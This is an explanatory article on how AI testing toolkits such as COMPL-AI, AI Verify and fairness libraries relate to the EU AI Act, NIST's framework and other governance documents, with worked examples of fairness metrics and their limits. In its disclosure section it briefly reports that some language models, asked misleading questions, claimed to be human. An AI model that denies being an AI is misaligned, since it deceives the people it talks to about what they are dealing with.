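# AI testing toolkits and AI governance frameworks: how they relate and what test results can prove

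## What testing toolkits and governance frameworks are

An AI governance framework is a law, standard, guideline or company policy that sets out what AI systems and the organisations behind them should achieve or do. An AI testing toolkit is software, together with procedures for using it, that tests a particular system and reports the results. Frameworks cover properties such as fairness, robustness and human oversight, while toolkits produce measurements such as an error rate or the share of tasks a model completes. Companies, regulators and buyers connect the two when they cite a test result as evidence that an organisation has kept a governance commitment. A governance commitment is a specific undertaking under a framework, legally required or voluntary, that an organisation can keep or break.

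### Fairness on paper and in software

Fairness appears in almost every framework, and programmers have written a good deal of software to measure it. The best-known framework in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released in January 2023. NIST counts fairness among the characteristics of a trustworthy system and describes it as including "concerns for equality and equity". It also acknowledges that fairness is hard to define, because perceptions of it differ between cultures and may shift with the application. The framework's instruction on fairness, Measure 2.11, is only to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, with no formula or number given.

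European law is more forceful but hardly more specific. Under the AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data behind a high-risk system must be examined for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The developer must also take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, but the article doesn't specify which measures are appropriate.

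Now the software. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, list four open-source toolkits for assessing fairness: IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn, Google's What-If and Aequitas. Suppose an employer uses a classifier, a model that sorts each case into one of a few categories, to shortlist job applicants. An analyst loads 400 past decisions into one of these libraries, along with each applicant's sex and a record of whether the applicant was in fact qualified. The figures here are invented:

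| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Shortlisted | 60 | 100 |
| Qualified | 72 | 120 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 54 | 90 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 6 | 10 |

Statistical parity compares the share of each group that is shortlisted. Here, that is 30% of women and 50% of men, a gap of 20 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio divides the women's share by the men's, giving 0.6. Equal opportunity compares only qualified applicants and shows no gap, since the classifier shortlisted 75% of them in both groups (54 of 72 women and 90 of 120 men). Equalised odds also compares unqualified applicants, and those rates differ: the classifier shortlisted about 5% of unqualified women and 12.5% of unqualified men.

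All four figures are correct. Arithmetic can't determine which of them bears on the employer's promise to be fair, and NIST leaves that choice, like the choice of thresholds, to human judgment. The figures also don't directly address Article 10 of the EU AI Act, because they describe the classifier's decisions, while Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train and test it. An analyst who wanted to use the figures as evidence about that data would have to explain the connection.

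### Four kinds of framework

The EU AI Act is the leading example of a framework with the force of law. The European Commission's *Article 6* classifies a system as high-risk if it forms part or all of a product that existing EU safety law requires a third party to assess. It also classifies a system as high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, unless the system poses no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products.

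Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must meet requirements in areas such as risk management, data and human oversight. Providers of general-purpose models that carry systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and the European Commission lists model evaluations among the ways to do so. The general-purpose rules have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Legislators postponed the rules to these dates in an amending regulation of July 2026, which the law firm Cooley summarises in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

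Standards come from specialist bodies, and organisations normally choose whether to follow them, although European harmonised standards carry legal weight. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, specifies an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation governs its use of AI. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, calls it "light on detail" and free of prescriptive requirements. Agarwal and Nene add that it does not directly address fairness. An employer could therefore follow ISO/IEC 42001 very well and still have the 20-point gap in the table above.

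NIST's framework is a voluntary guideline. NIST divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions:

- Govern covers the organisation itself: its policies, its lines of responsibility and its attitude to risk. It runs through the other three.
- Map establishes the context, including what the system is for and whom it might affect, and should leave the organisation able to decide whether to go ahead at all.
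- Measure analyses and tracks the risks that Map has identified.
- Manage allocates resources to those risks and covers the response, up to switching a system off.

The Measure function of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) calls for testing. Organisations should test a system before deployment and regularly while it operates, record their test sets and metrics, and show how the system performs in conditions similar to actual use. They should also document any risk that they will not or cannot measure, and check whether the metrics themselves are working. *Explaining the Crosswalk*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out that the AI RMF has no technical testing toolkit. NIST states on the framework's page that it is revising version 1.0.

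Company policies are the fourth kind. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the first version tied levels of model capability to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. But a company can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic substantially changed this one in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect that July. Checking whether the company has kept a commitment therefore requires knowing which version contained it.

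### Four kinds of toolkit

The fairness libraries above belong to the oldest family, metric libraries for classifiers. They compute metrics from the model's outputs, the correct answers and usually a label for each person's group. Some also include techniques for reducing bias during training, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library, contains over eighty ready-made attacks and defences for testing how easily a model is fooled by altered inputs. These methods suit classifiers because classifiers have few possible outputs and the correct answers are often already recorded.

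A language model writes free text, so testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark suite such as Stanford University's HELM combines many benchmarks and runs different models under the same conditions. A well-known weakness of public benchmarks is that a model may have been trained on the questions and can then answer from memory. Secret test data avoid this problem. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data.

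Agents need a different kind of test. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, so a tester can learn little from a single answer. The tester instead builds a contained environment, sets a task, and checks what the agent did and the state in which it left the environment. Inspect, an open-source package from the UK's AI Security Institute, supports such tests. For organisations that have to design their own, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method that covers agents as well as simpler models. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The framework is a draft, and it provides a method for constructing tests rather than a collection of them.

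Finally, reporting tools gather results into a document that people outside the technical team can read. Some also record process checks, which use documents to check that an organisation has done something, such as naming a person responsible for the system. Singapore's AI Verify does both and includes a set of metric libraries, so these four families overlap in practice.

The European Commission distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. A model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Benchmark suites mostly score models, but the Act's high-risk requirements apply to systems. If the employer in the example had built its shortlisting software on a commercial language model, the model's published benchmark scores would be weak evidence about the shortlist, because the employer's instructions, data and settings also affect it.

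### The chain from commitment to claim

Several steps separate a promise from a statement that someone has kept it, and people make a separate decision at each one. The table shows these steps for the employer.

| Link | In the hiring example | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The employer undertakes to screen applicants fairly | The wording is so loose that no conduct would break it |
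| Requirement | Equally qualified women and men must have the same chance of reaching the shortlist | It omits part of the commitment, such as fairness to disabled applicants |
| Measure | The equal opportunity gap, computed on past applicants | The "qualified" labels reflect the prejudices of earlier recruiters |
| Threshold | A gap of at most 5 percentage points | The employer chose 5 because it knew the system would pass |
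| Result | A gap of 0 among 400 applicants | The sample is too small to detect a gap of 5 |
| Claim | "Our screening is fair" | One metric and one pair of groups cannot carry so broad a statement |

Each link can fail while all the others hold. In the result row, the gap of exactly zero is calculated from only 72 qualified women and 120 qualified men. With numbers that small, a standard 95% confidence interval for the gap extends about 13 points in either direction, so the data are compatible with a real disadvantage more than twice the permitted size. This failure is easy to miss because a gap of zero looks conclusive, and NIST asks for measures of uncertainty alongside test results for this sort of reason. More applicants would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct the labels, which might be just as biased in a sample of 40,000.

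People are perhaps most tempted to overstate the last link. NIST warns that a system is not necessarily fair just because its harmful biases have been mitigated. For example, its predictions may be roughly balanced across demographic groups, but people with disabilities may be unable to use it. The employer's claim about such a system could be false even if every number in the test report were accurate.

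### The five-layer model

Agarwal and Nene's September 2025 model organises much of the same material into five layers, according to who is responsible for each. Governments and multilateral organisations write the laws and policies in the first layer. Standards organisations are responsible for the second layer, standards that state detailed requirements, and the third, standardised assessment procedures that set out a test method for each requirement. Researchers and industry supply the tools and metrics in the fourth layer. In the fifth, developers and auditors certify that a system meets the requirements of the layers above. The layers narrow in scope, from a law that requires fairness in general to a certificate for one system.

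For fairness, the paper finds that the layers are unevenly filled. There are many laws and principles at the top, and the open-source toolkits are in the fourth layer. There are few independent certification schemes, and developers assess themselves without outside validation. India, the paper's national example, has a government standard from its Telecommunication Engineering Centre that covers both requirements and procedures, including a template for the final report. The standard applies only to tabular data and supervised learning, in which models are trained on examples with known answers. An official tool to go with it, Nishpaksh, was still in development.

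The model is useful for finding such gaps. Its validation is weaker than the paper suggests, because it consisted only of sorting existing documents into layers for two topics, fairness and the reporting of AI incidents. This cannot show that passing through all five layers makes a system fairer. (Agarwal, who works in India's telecommunications department, also helped devise the Fairness Score, a combined metric that the Indian standard uses.) The chain also includes thresholds, which have no layer of their own in the model, and company policies, which fall outside it because the paper excludes corporate governance.

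The layers did not quite develop in order from law to certificate. Principles came first, in what FPF calls a burst of activity in the late 2010s. Agarwal and Nene summarise reviews of that literature, which found plenty about values but little concrete guidance, and governments turned to toolkits to apply the principles they had written. Singapore, for example, issued a voluntary model framework in 2019, a self-assessment checklist in 2020 and the AI Verify software in 2022, according to FPF's *AI Verify*.

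Much of the code in AI Verify comes from older open-source libraries, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which its developers first described in a 2018 paper. International procedures for assessing fairness, which should connect standards to tools, lagged behind both. When Agarwal and Nene surveyed these procedures, the two they listed were still drafts. Tools have therefore probably influenced governance frameworks to some extent. For example, the actions NIST suggests for Measure 2.11 include computing the statistical parity difference and the equal opportunity difference, both of which AI Fairness 360 already calculated before NIST published its framework.

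## Turning a written requirement into a measurement

A developer who wants to test a model against the EU AI Act must first decide what a phrase such as "appropriate level" means in terms of something software can count. COMPL-AI, which ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released in October 2024, was the first attempt to do this for language models across the whole Act. The method, as Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, describe it, has four steps:

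1. Collect every provision that applies to high-risk systems or to general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk.
2. Restate each provision as a technical requirement, meaning a property of the model that AI researchers already study.
3. Attach existing benchmarks to the requirement.
4. Convert each result to a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and average the scores.

The outcome was 18 technical requirements and, according to INSAIT (2024), 27 benchmarks.

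The researchers tested each model on its own because they had no access to the other components of the systems that use it. They grouped the requirements under six principles from Recital 27 of the Act. A recital is part of an EU law's preamble, and *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a dashboard that the bank BNP Paribas based on COMPL-AI, notes that the principles in this one are not binding. The 18 requirements therefore differ in their legal basis. The robustness requirement comes from an article that binds providers, while the one on toxic content rests mostly on recitals.

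### Robustness: from Article 15 to misspelled questions

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Guldimann and colleagues interpreted this to include giving the same answer despite harmless changes to a question's wording, such as a misspelling.

The test starts with 500 multiple-choice questions drawn at random from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Software alters the questions in ten ways, such as adding typos, changing the dialect or using synonyms, none of which should change the right answer. The score is the model's accuracy on the altered questions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A model that gets 80% of the originals right and 76% of the altered ones scores 0.95.

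Dividing by the original accuracy separates robustness from knowledge, so a model with low accuracy can still score well. Mistral-7B answered only 59% of MMLU questions correctly but scored 0.98 on this test. Every model that took it scored at least 0.94, and the large differences in robustness came from four other tests that the researchers averaged with it. Two of them make small changes that do alter the right answer, such as turning a favourable film review into a hostile one, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. Mistral-7B scored 0.12 on the film reviews, and its overall robustness was 0.53. The remaining two check for contradictions, for example in forecasts of how many people will have climbed Everest, a number that can't fall.

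So a reader who sees "robustness: 0.53" might wrongly conclude that typos easily confuse the model. Article 15 does not rank the five abilities or suggest weighing them equally, and the researchers did not say what score would count as "appropriate".

### Disclosure: from Article 50 to 74 questions

Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI. The researchers used ChatGPT to write 74 yes-or-no questions about whether the model is human. Some are straightforward and others are deliberately misleading, such as a request to verify its "human status". The correct answer is always no, and the score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Claude 3 Opus scored 1.00, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.59 and Yi-34B, an open model from the Chinese company 01.AI, 0.36.

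This test stays close to the article's purpose, and a score of 0.36 is a clear warning. A perfect score is weaker evidence, because the provider must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, whether or not they ask. The test covers only the model, so it can't show whether the service as a whole does this. A chat service could run on a model with a perfect score and still leave most of its users unaware, while a notice at the top of the screen might inform everyone even if the model would claim to be human.

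Each answer also has more effect on a score when a test has fewer questions. Quériaux and colleagues describe a review at BNP Paribas in which someone asked what a disclosure score of 0.50 was based on. Staff had to search a 209-line log to find the ten responses that had produced it. With ten responses, one different answer changes the score by 0.10.

### Interpretability: from Article 13 to calibration error

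Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. Researchers can interpret simple models well, such as short decision trees, but when COMPL-AI appeared, their methods for looking inside large language models did not scale to realistic uses. Guldimann and colleagues instead measured whether a model's confidence in its answers matches how often it is right.

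Expected calibration error is the usual metric for this. A tester sorts the model's answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages those differences, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it is 90% confident and gets 45 right, or 75%, a difference of 15 points. On the other 40 it is 50% confident and gets 22 right, or 55%, a difference of 5 points. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, or 0.11, compared with zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

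COMPL-AI measures this with two tests. In one, the model answers trivia questions and then, in a second prompt, assesses whether each answer was correct. In the other, the model picks a film title to match a string of emoji, and the software compares the probabilities the model assigned to the options with the right answer. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.98 on the two tests combined, and Qwen1.5-72B scored 0.61.

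Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that calibration misses parts of interpretability, and those parts are large. A bank employee who learns that a model is 90% confident in refusing a loan still doesn't know why it refused. Calibration is also a limited guide to trust. A model that is always 50% confident and right half the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the employee tell right answers from wrong ones.

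### Where the translation stopped

Guldimann and colleagues found nothing they could measure for two requirements. One is explainability, which Article 13 mentions separately in its list of what a provider's instructions for use should contain. A language model will explain its answers when asked, but the researchers judged these explanations too unreliable to count, and they knew of no rigorous way to measure how explainable an answer is.

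The other is corrigibility. The word comes from Article 7, which covers additions to the list of high-risk uses. One factor it considers is how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. Guldimann and colleagues turned this into a desirable property of models, but found that it had no agreed technical definition and no benchmark. They also noted that it depends heavily on the rest of the system. A wrongly refused loan, for example, is reversible if the bank has an appeals desk, whatever model it uses.

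Four more of the 18 requirements have no benchmark of their own. Providers fill in forms for two of them, the general description of the model and its environmental impact, and the other two only summarise results from elsewhere in the suite. That leaves 12 with benchmark scores. For the BNP Paribas dashboard, named human reviewers score explainability and corrigibility using a written guide.

Human oversight is not one of the 18. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that the principle concerns society and whole systems and imposes no technical requirement on the underlying model. That conclusion follows from their decision to test only models. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) looked at deployed systems instead and wrote seven automatic checks for oversight under Article 14. One of their test cases was a financial advice chatbot that sent out 12,000 answers a day, of which staff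 reviewed 50. The software calculated how many answers staff would have to sample to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence, and 50 was far too few. Parts of oversight can therefore be measured when the tester can observe the people doing it, although none of the seven checks covers whether a reviewer would recognise a bad answer.

### Twelve models in 2024

Guldimann and colleagues ran the suite on 12 models, all now outdated. Nine were open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, and the three closed models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, with GPT-4 Turbo at the top. Every model scored at least 0.96 on harmful content, but scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.80 for resistance to cyberattack and from 0.37 to 0.63 for fairness. Strong general ability did not guarantee high scores in other areas. For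 example, Qwen1.5-72B was among the better open models on capabilities but came last on both interpretability and fairness.

Four of the 12 scored requirements told the researchers very little:

- They could not assess training data, because they had no access to it.
- Every model scored 0 on watermarking, a hidden statistical mark in generated text, because none of the developers offered one that the researchers could test.
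- Every model scored 1 on privacy. The test supplied names from a public text collection and checked whether the model could complete the matching email addresses, but the researchers didn't know what personal data the models had seen in training.
- Every model scored at least 0.98 on copyright, where the test looked for memorised passages from a set of popular books.

The paper itself describes the privacy and copyright benchmarks as largely ineffective. The copyright benchmark also has a more basic problem, because Article 53 requires the provider to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and prompting a model cannot show whether the provider has one.

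The averaging is also open to question. Guldimann and colleagues used simple averages because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. But the paper gives two overall scores, one averaged over principles and one over technical requirements, and they can rank models differently. Yi-34B scores higher than Mixtral-8x7B on the first (0.75 to 0.74) and lower on the second (0.68 to 0.69). More importantly, a high score for politeness can offset a low one for security in an average. A provider has to meet every requirement that applies to it, so a high average wouldn't excuse failing one of them.

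Guldimann and colleagues found that none of the models fully complied with the Act, mainly because their developers had published too little about training methods and data. This finding concerns documentation, and the researchers say they cannot convert the models' test scores into conclusions about compliance until official standards exist. INSAIT was less careful in its announcement. It said that several high-performing models fell short of regulatory requirements and, in the same sentence, that many scored only around 50% on cybersecurity and fairness, although nothing in the Act makes 50% a failing mark.

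### The suite and its leaderboard since then

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt *COMPL-AI*. In March 2026 its software page listed 27 benchmarks. Nine of these measured capabilities, up from five in 2024, although the project had criticised AI developers for concentrating on capabilities. The list had no benchmarks for training data, copyright, privacy, watermarking or human oversight, and calibration was still the only test of interpretability. A new heading, societal alignment, included tests of honesty and factual accuracy. The suite's developers were also planning to cover the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

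The second version runs on the Inspect package and grades some answers differently. For example, it uses the model's written answer to grade multiple-choice questions, whereas the first version used the probabilities the model assigned to each option. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI warn users not to compare scores across the two versions, even on the same benchmark. A company's score could therefore rise or fall without any change to its model.

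In early 2025 LatticeFlow AI reported that two small DeepSeek models ranked lowest for cybersecurity on its public leaderboard, *compl-ai-board*. By September 2025 the board's newest files were about nine months old, so it was already a poor guide to the models that companies were buying.

More recent results from adaptations of COMPL-AI show that a requirement's name does not reliably indicate what was measured. Quériaux and colleagues tested four open models in 2026 and kept COMPL-AI's robustness requirement. All four scored a perfect 1.000, including a Mistral 7B model, although Mistral-7B had scored 0.53 in 2024. The full test needs word probabilities, which the bank's setup did not expose, so the dashboard used a simpler check and marked the substitution. All four models scored 0.728 on privacy because that test scanned a fixed set of 230 invented banking documents and did not involve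 the models.

A newer benchmark, LARA, produced far worse results than COMPL-AI did. According to the French magazine ActuIA, it tested in May 2026 whether 12 models followed EU data protection and AI law across more than 3,000 scenarios. None fully did, and some broke the rules in up to 93% of cases. The models differ from those tested in 2024, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is probably due more to what each team chose to count than to any decline in the models.

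### Why a fairness metric is a policy choice

A better test could bring a measurement of robustness or disclosure closer to the requirement. Fairness is harder because correct measurements can conflict, as they did for the shortlisting classifier. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. A model accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

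The model accepts 45 people from group A (40 qualified and 5 unqualified) and 24 from group B (16 qualified and 8 unqualified). Its error rates are the same for both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. But group B gets only 53% as many places as group A, well below the four-fifths that US regulators treat as a warning sign. Also, 89% of the people accepted from group A are qualified, compared with 67% from group B, so a manager has reason to trust the model's choices more for group A.

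The employer can close any one of these gaps. The table shows what happens when the employer changes its decisions for group B but not for group A. The last column uses the formula from one of COMPL-AI's two fairness tests, in which a model guesses from a list of personal details whether someone has a high income. The formula averages the gap in acceptance rates with the larger of the two gaps in equalised odds, and subtracts the result from 1.

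| Decision rule | Accepted, A and B | Gap in acceptance rate | Largest gap in equalised odds | Qualified among those accepted, A and B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates | 45 and 24 | 21 points | 0 | 89% and 67% | 0.895 |
| Same number accepted | 45 and 45 | 0 | 21 points | 89% and 44% | 0.894 |
| Same share qualified | 45 and 18 | 27 points | 7.5 points | 89% and 89% | 0.828 |

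In the second row, the model accepts all 20 qualified applicants from group B, but it must add 25 unqualified ones to reach 45. An unqualified applicant from group B then has a 31% chance of being accepted, against 10% for one from group A. In the third row, the model accepts the original 16 qualified applicants from group B and only 2 unqualified ones, so an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be accepted as one from group B.

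No cleverer model of the same general kind would escape this. Chouldechova proved it in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a paper prompted by a dispute over software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified (its base rate), TPR the share of qualified applicants whom the model accepts, FPR the share of unqualified applicants whom it accepts, and PPV the share of accepted applicants who are qualified. These quantities always satisfy

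FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The equation gives 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10 for group A and 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10 for group B. If two groups have the same TPR and PPV but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. The main exception is a model that never accepts an unqualified person.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It concerns three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, in the sense used above, the average score of qualified people must be the same across groups, and so must the average score of unqualified people. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Equal acceptance rates and equal error rates also conflict. When base rates differ, a model can achieve both only by accepting qualified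 and unqualified people at the same rate, which means its decisions don't distinguish between them.

Which gap matters depends on facts that aren't in the table. If prejudice shaped the "qualified" labels, equal error rates are measured against a biased record. If the job is surgery, few people would accept the policy in the second row. COMPL-AI's formula gives the first two rows practically the same score, even though the two policies have very different results for applicants. The formula ignores the share of accepted people who are qualified, and an employer who equalises that share across groups gets a lower score.

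The income test also ignores accuracy, since COMPL-AI measures ability elsewhere. A model that put everybody in the same income class would score a perfect 1. Mistral-7B and Yi-34B both scored 1.00, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether they did this.

These calculations also require knowing which group each person belongs to, which is often sensitive information. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act extended the legal basis for processing personal data for certain kinds of bias detection, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

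### Engineers, standard-setters and judges

Translating the Act early has practical value because developers have to build their systems before courts have ruled on it. Guldimann and colleagues offered COMPL-AI as a starting point for official standards and as proof that at least some of the Act's requirements can be turned into workable tests. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed it at the launch as a "first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements.

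Trying to turn a requirement into a measurement also shows which requirements can't be measured. It is better to learn that explainability has no test before a regulator demands a score for it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, urges the bodies that write EU standards not to set requirements that even the best researchers don't yet know how to meet. It counts robustness and bias detection among the open problems.

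Paul and Nandy argue instead that turning a requirement into a measurement exposes hidden judgments. An auditor who decides that a chatbot is robust enough has set a threshold, perhaps without stating it. Their software has 43 pass-or-fail checks and records the choices behind each one so that others can dispute them. To test for biased wording in financial advice, for example, they chose eight measurable features, including how cautious the advice is and how strongly it recommends something. Three of the eight changed with the customer's apparent age, income, region or gender. On two deployed systems, the software found all 12 problems that a manual audit had found. On the larger job it took 18 hours of work, compared with 72 for the manual audit.

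Guldimann and colleagues concede that legislators write broad requirements partly to leave judges room for discretion. A judge decides what is "appropriate" for one system after hearing from the people it affected, and must give reasons for a decision that a higher court can overturn. An engineer who writes a formula settles the question in advance for every system, without hearing from the people affected. Guldimann and colleagues say that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software, but its defaults can still spread. Two years after COMPL-AI's release, BNP Paribas was reviewing models against the tool's list of requirements, on a dashboard that adds the bank's own weights and colour bands. Quériaux and colleagues mention that programmers had written the list into the code of an early version of the dashboard, so every dispute over a weight meant releasing new software.

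The objection applies more strongly to some requirements than to others. Engineers can settle whether typos should change a model's answer, and hardly anyone would want a court to rule on it. But a judge has to decide which of three unequal outcomes amounts to unlawful discrimination, and the impossibility theorem means that no technical progress will change that. Paul and Nandy's remedy of declaring every choice helps, since a court can at least see what it is being asked to accept. Declaring a choice doesn't make it legitimate, though, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their "failures" are failures under their own reading of the Act.

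Another way to measure compliance relies on lawyers' judgment instead of a formula for fairness or robustness. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a language model wrote 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, and legal experts marked whether and how each system violated particular articles of the Act. The benchmark scores other language models on how well they reproduce the experts' verdicts. But the experts judged descriptions, and a provider's description of a system can be wrong in ways that only testing the system would reveal.

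## Technical tests and process checks: the design of AI Verify

COMPL-AI examined only models, so it could not check facts about an organisation, such as whether a provider has a copyright policy or whether staff supervise a chatbot. Singapore's AI Verify covers such facts through documents that companies are asked to provide. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched it in May 2022 with the country's data protection regulator, and companies use it voluntarily. It consists of a testing framework and a toolkit. The framework is a checklist organised under 11 principles. The toolkit is software that runs technical tests on a model, records a company's answers to the checklist, and combines the test results and answers in a report.

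In *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, the country's digital ministry (MDDI) described AI Verify as the next step after its written guidance, meant to help companies be open about their AI products and build trust. A customer deciding whether to trust a lender's credit model would want to know how often the model is wrong and who at the lender will correct a mistake. Software can measure the error rate, but only the lender's own records can show who is responsible for corrections. In *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance*, Yeong (2022) listed another advantage of combining technical tests and process checks in one self-testing toolkit: it eases companies' worries about commercially sensitive information, because they can run the software on their own computers without sharing their data or models.

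### One item from principle to document

The checklist has four levels: principles, outcomes, processes and evidence. The first item in IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the version of May 2025, runs as follows:

- The principle is transparency, which IMDA defines as the ability to provide "responsible disclosure to those affected by AI systems".
- Outcome 1.1 is that the company, where possible, tells users and other affected people about the system's purpose, limitations and risks at suitable points and in an accessible way.
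- Process 1.1.1 is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, covering matters such as the purpose and context of the communication.
- The evidence is the policy document.

The company then marks the item "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable". According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*, "Yes" means that the company has implemented the item and has documents to prove it. A company that chooses either of the other answers should give its reasons. (The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA that maintains the software.)

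Suppose the employer from the earlier example applies this item to its shortlisting classifier. A manager writes two pages on what the company will tell job applicants, files them and marks "Yes", although nobody has told an applicant anything yet. Item 1.1.2 covers that step by requiring correspondence that tells people the company uses AI, while item 1.1.4 covers telling them which factors led to a decision. To judge whether the employer is transparent, a reader therefore has to look at several answers together.

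Technical tests follow the same structure, with measured values in place of the document. For item 7.1.1, which covers fairness, the system's owner chooses a fairness metric, compares error rates across groups and records the values the software produces.

### Why one page counts 106 checks and another 85

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page lists 106 checks under the 11 principles. *AIVT 2.0 Features*, part of the foundation's toolkit documentation, gives a total of 85 "testable criteria", but this figure comes from a different checklist.

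The 85 checks belong to an older list for traditional AI, meaning models that classify cases or predict numbers. That list was already in use by June 2023, when the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) included the same checks. In May 2025 IMDA published a longer checklist that also covers generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The toolkit's documentation kept the total of 85.

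The 106 checks are probably the ones that apply to generative AI. IMDA's May 2025 document contains 112 items, of which 94 apply to both generative and traditional AI, 10 only to generative AI and 8 only to traditional AI. So 104 items apply to generative AI, and for seven of the 11 principles the number of items matches the number on the foundation's page.

| Principle | Older checklist | May 2025 document, generative AI | Foundation's page |
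|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| Explainability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Security | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Robustness | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Fairness | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Data governance | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| Human agency and oversight | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 1 | 2 | 6 |
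| **Total** | **85** | **104** | **106** |

The number of checks under a principle is a poor guide to the principle's importance. In the sample report, the same item on tracing where data came from appears under both reproducibility and data governance, so a company without these records gets two "No" answers for one failing. The only explainability check for generative AI is whether the company has documented why it chose a less explainable model.

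Some of the changes in the table also affect what a company has to consider. Five of the 11 fairness items in the May 2025 document apply only to traditional AI, including choosing a fairness metric and identifying sensitive characteristics such as race and gender. Those two items would no longer apply to an employer who replaced a shortlisting classifier with a language model, although the choices would matter just as much to applicants.

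### What the software measures

Only five of the 112 checklist items call for a technical test. The standard reports from the AI Verify toolkit include technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. For the other eight principles, they contain only the company's answers to the checklist. The toolkit handles models that work on tables of data or images. A user loads the model file and a set of test data, and the software evaluates the model's outputs without examining its internal workings.

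For classifiers, the fairness test computes error rates separately for each group and reports the differences. The user can choose from eight metrics with the help of a decision tree in the software. Four are calculated among cases with the same true answer, such as the true positive rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the model accepts. The other four are calculated among cases with the same prediction, such as the false discovery rate, the share of accepted applicants who are unqualified. Because these metrics can conflict, as Chouldechova proved, the choice of metric may determine whether the report shows a gap.

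The explainability test estimates how much each feature, such as income or age, contributes to the model's predictions. One of its three methods uses Shapley values, which come from the mathematics of dividing a shared payoff among players. Suppose a model puts the average borrower's risk of default at 20% and one particular borrower's at 40%. Using only that borrower's income, the estimate is 30%, and using only the loan amount, it is 26%. Income therefore adds 10 points if the software counts it first and 14 if second, for an average of 12. The loan amount adds 6 or 10 points, for an average of 8. The two averages add up to the 20-point difference between this borrower's risk and the average borrower's.

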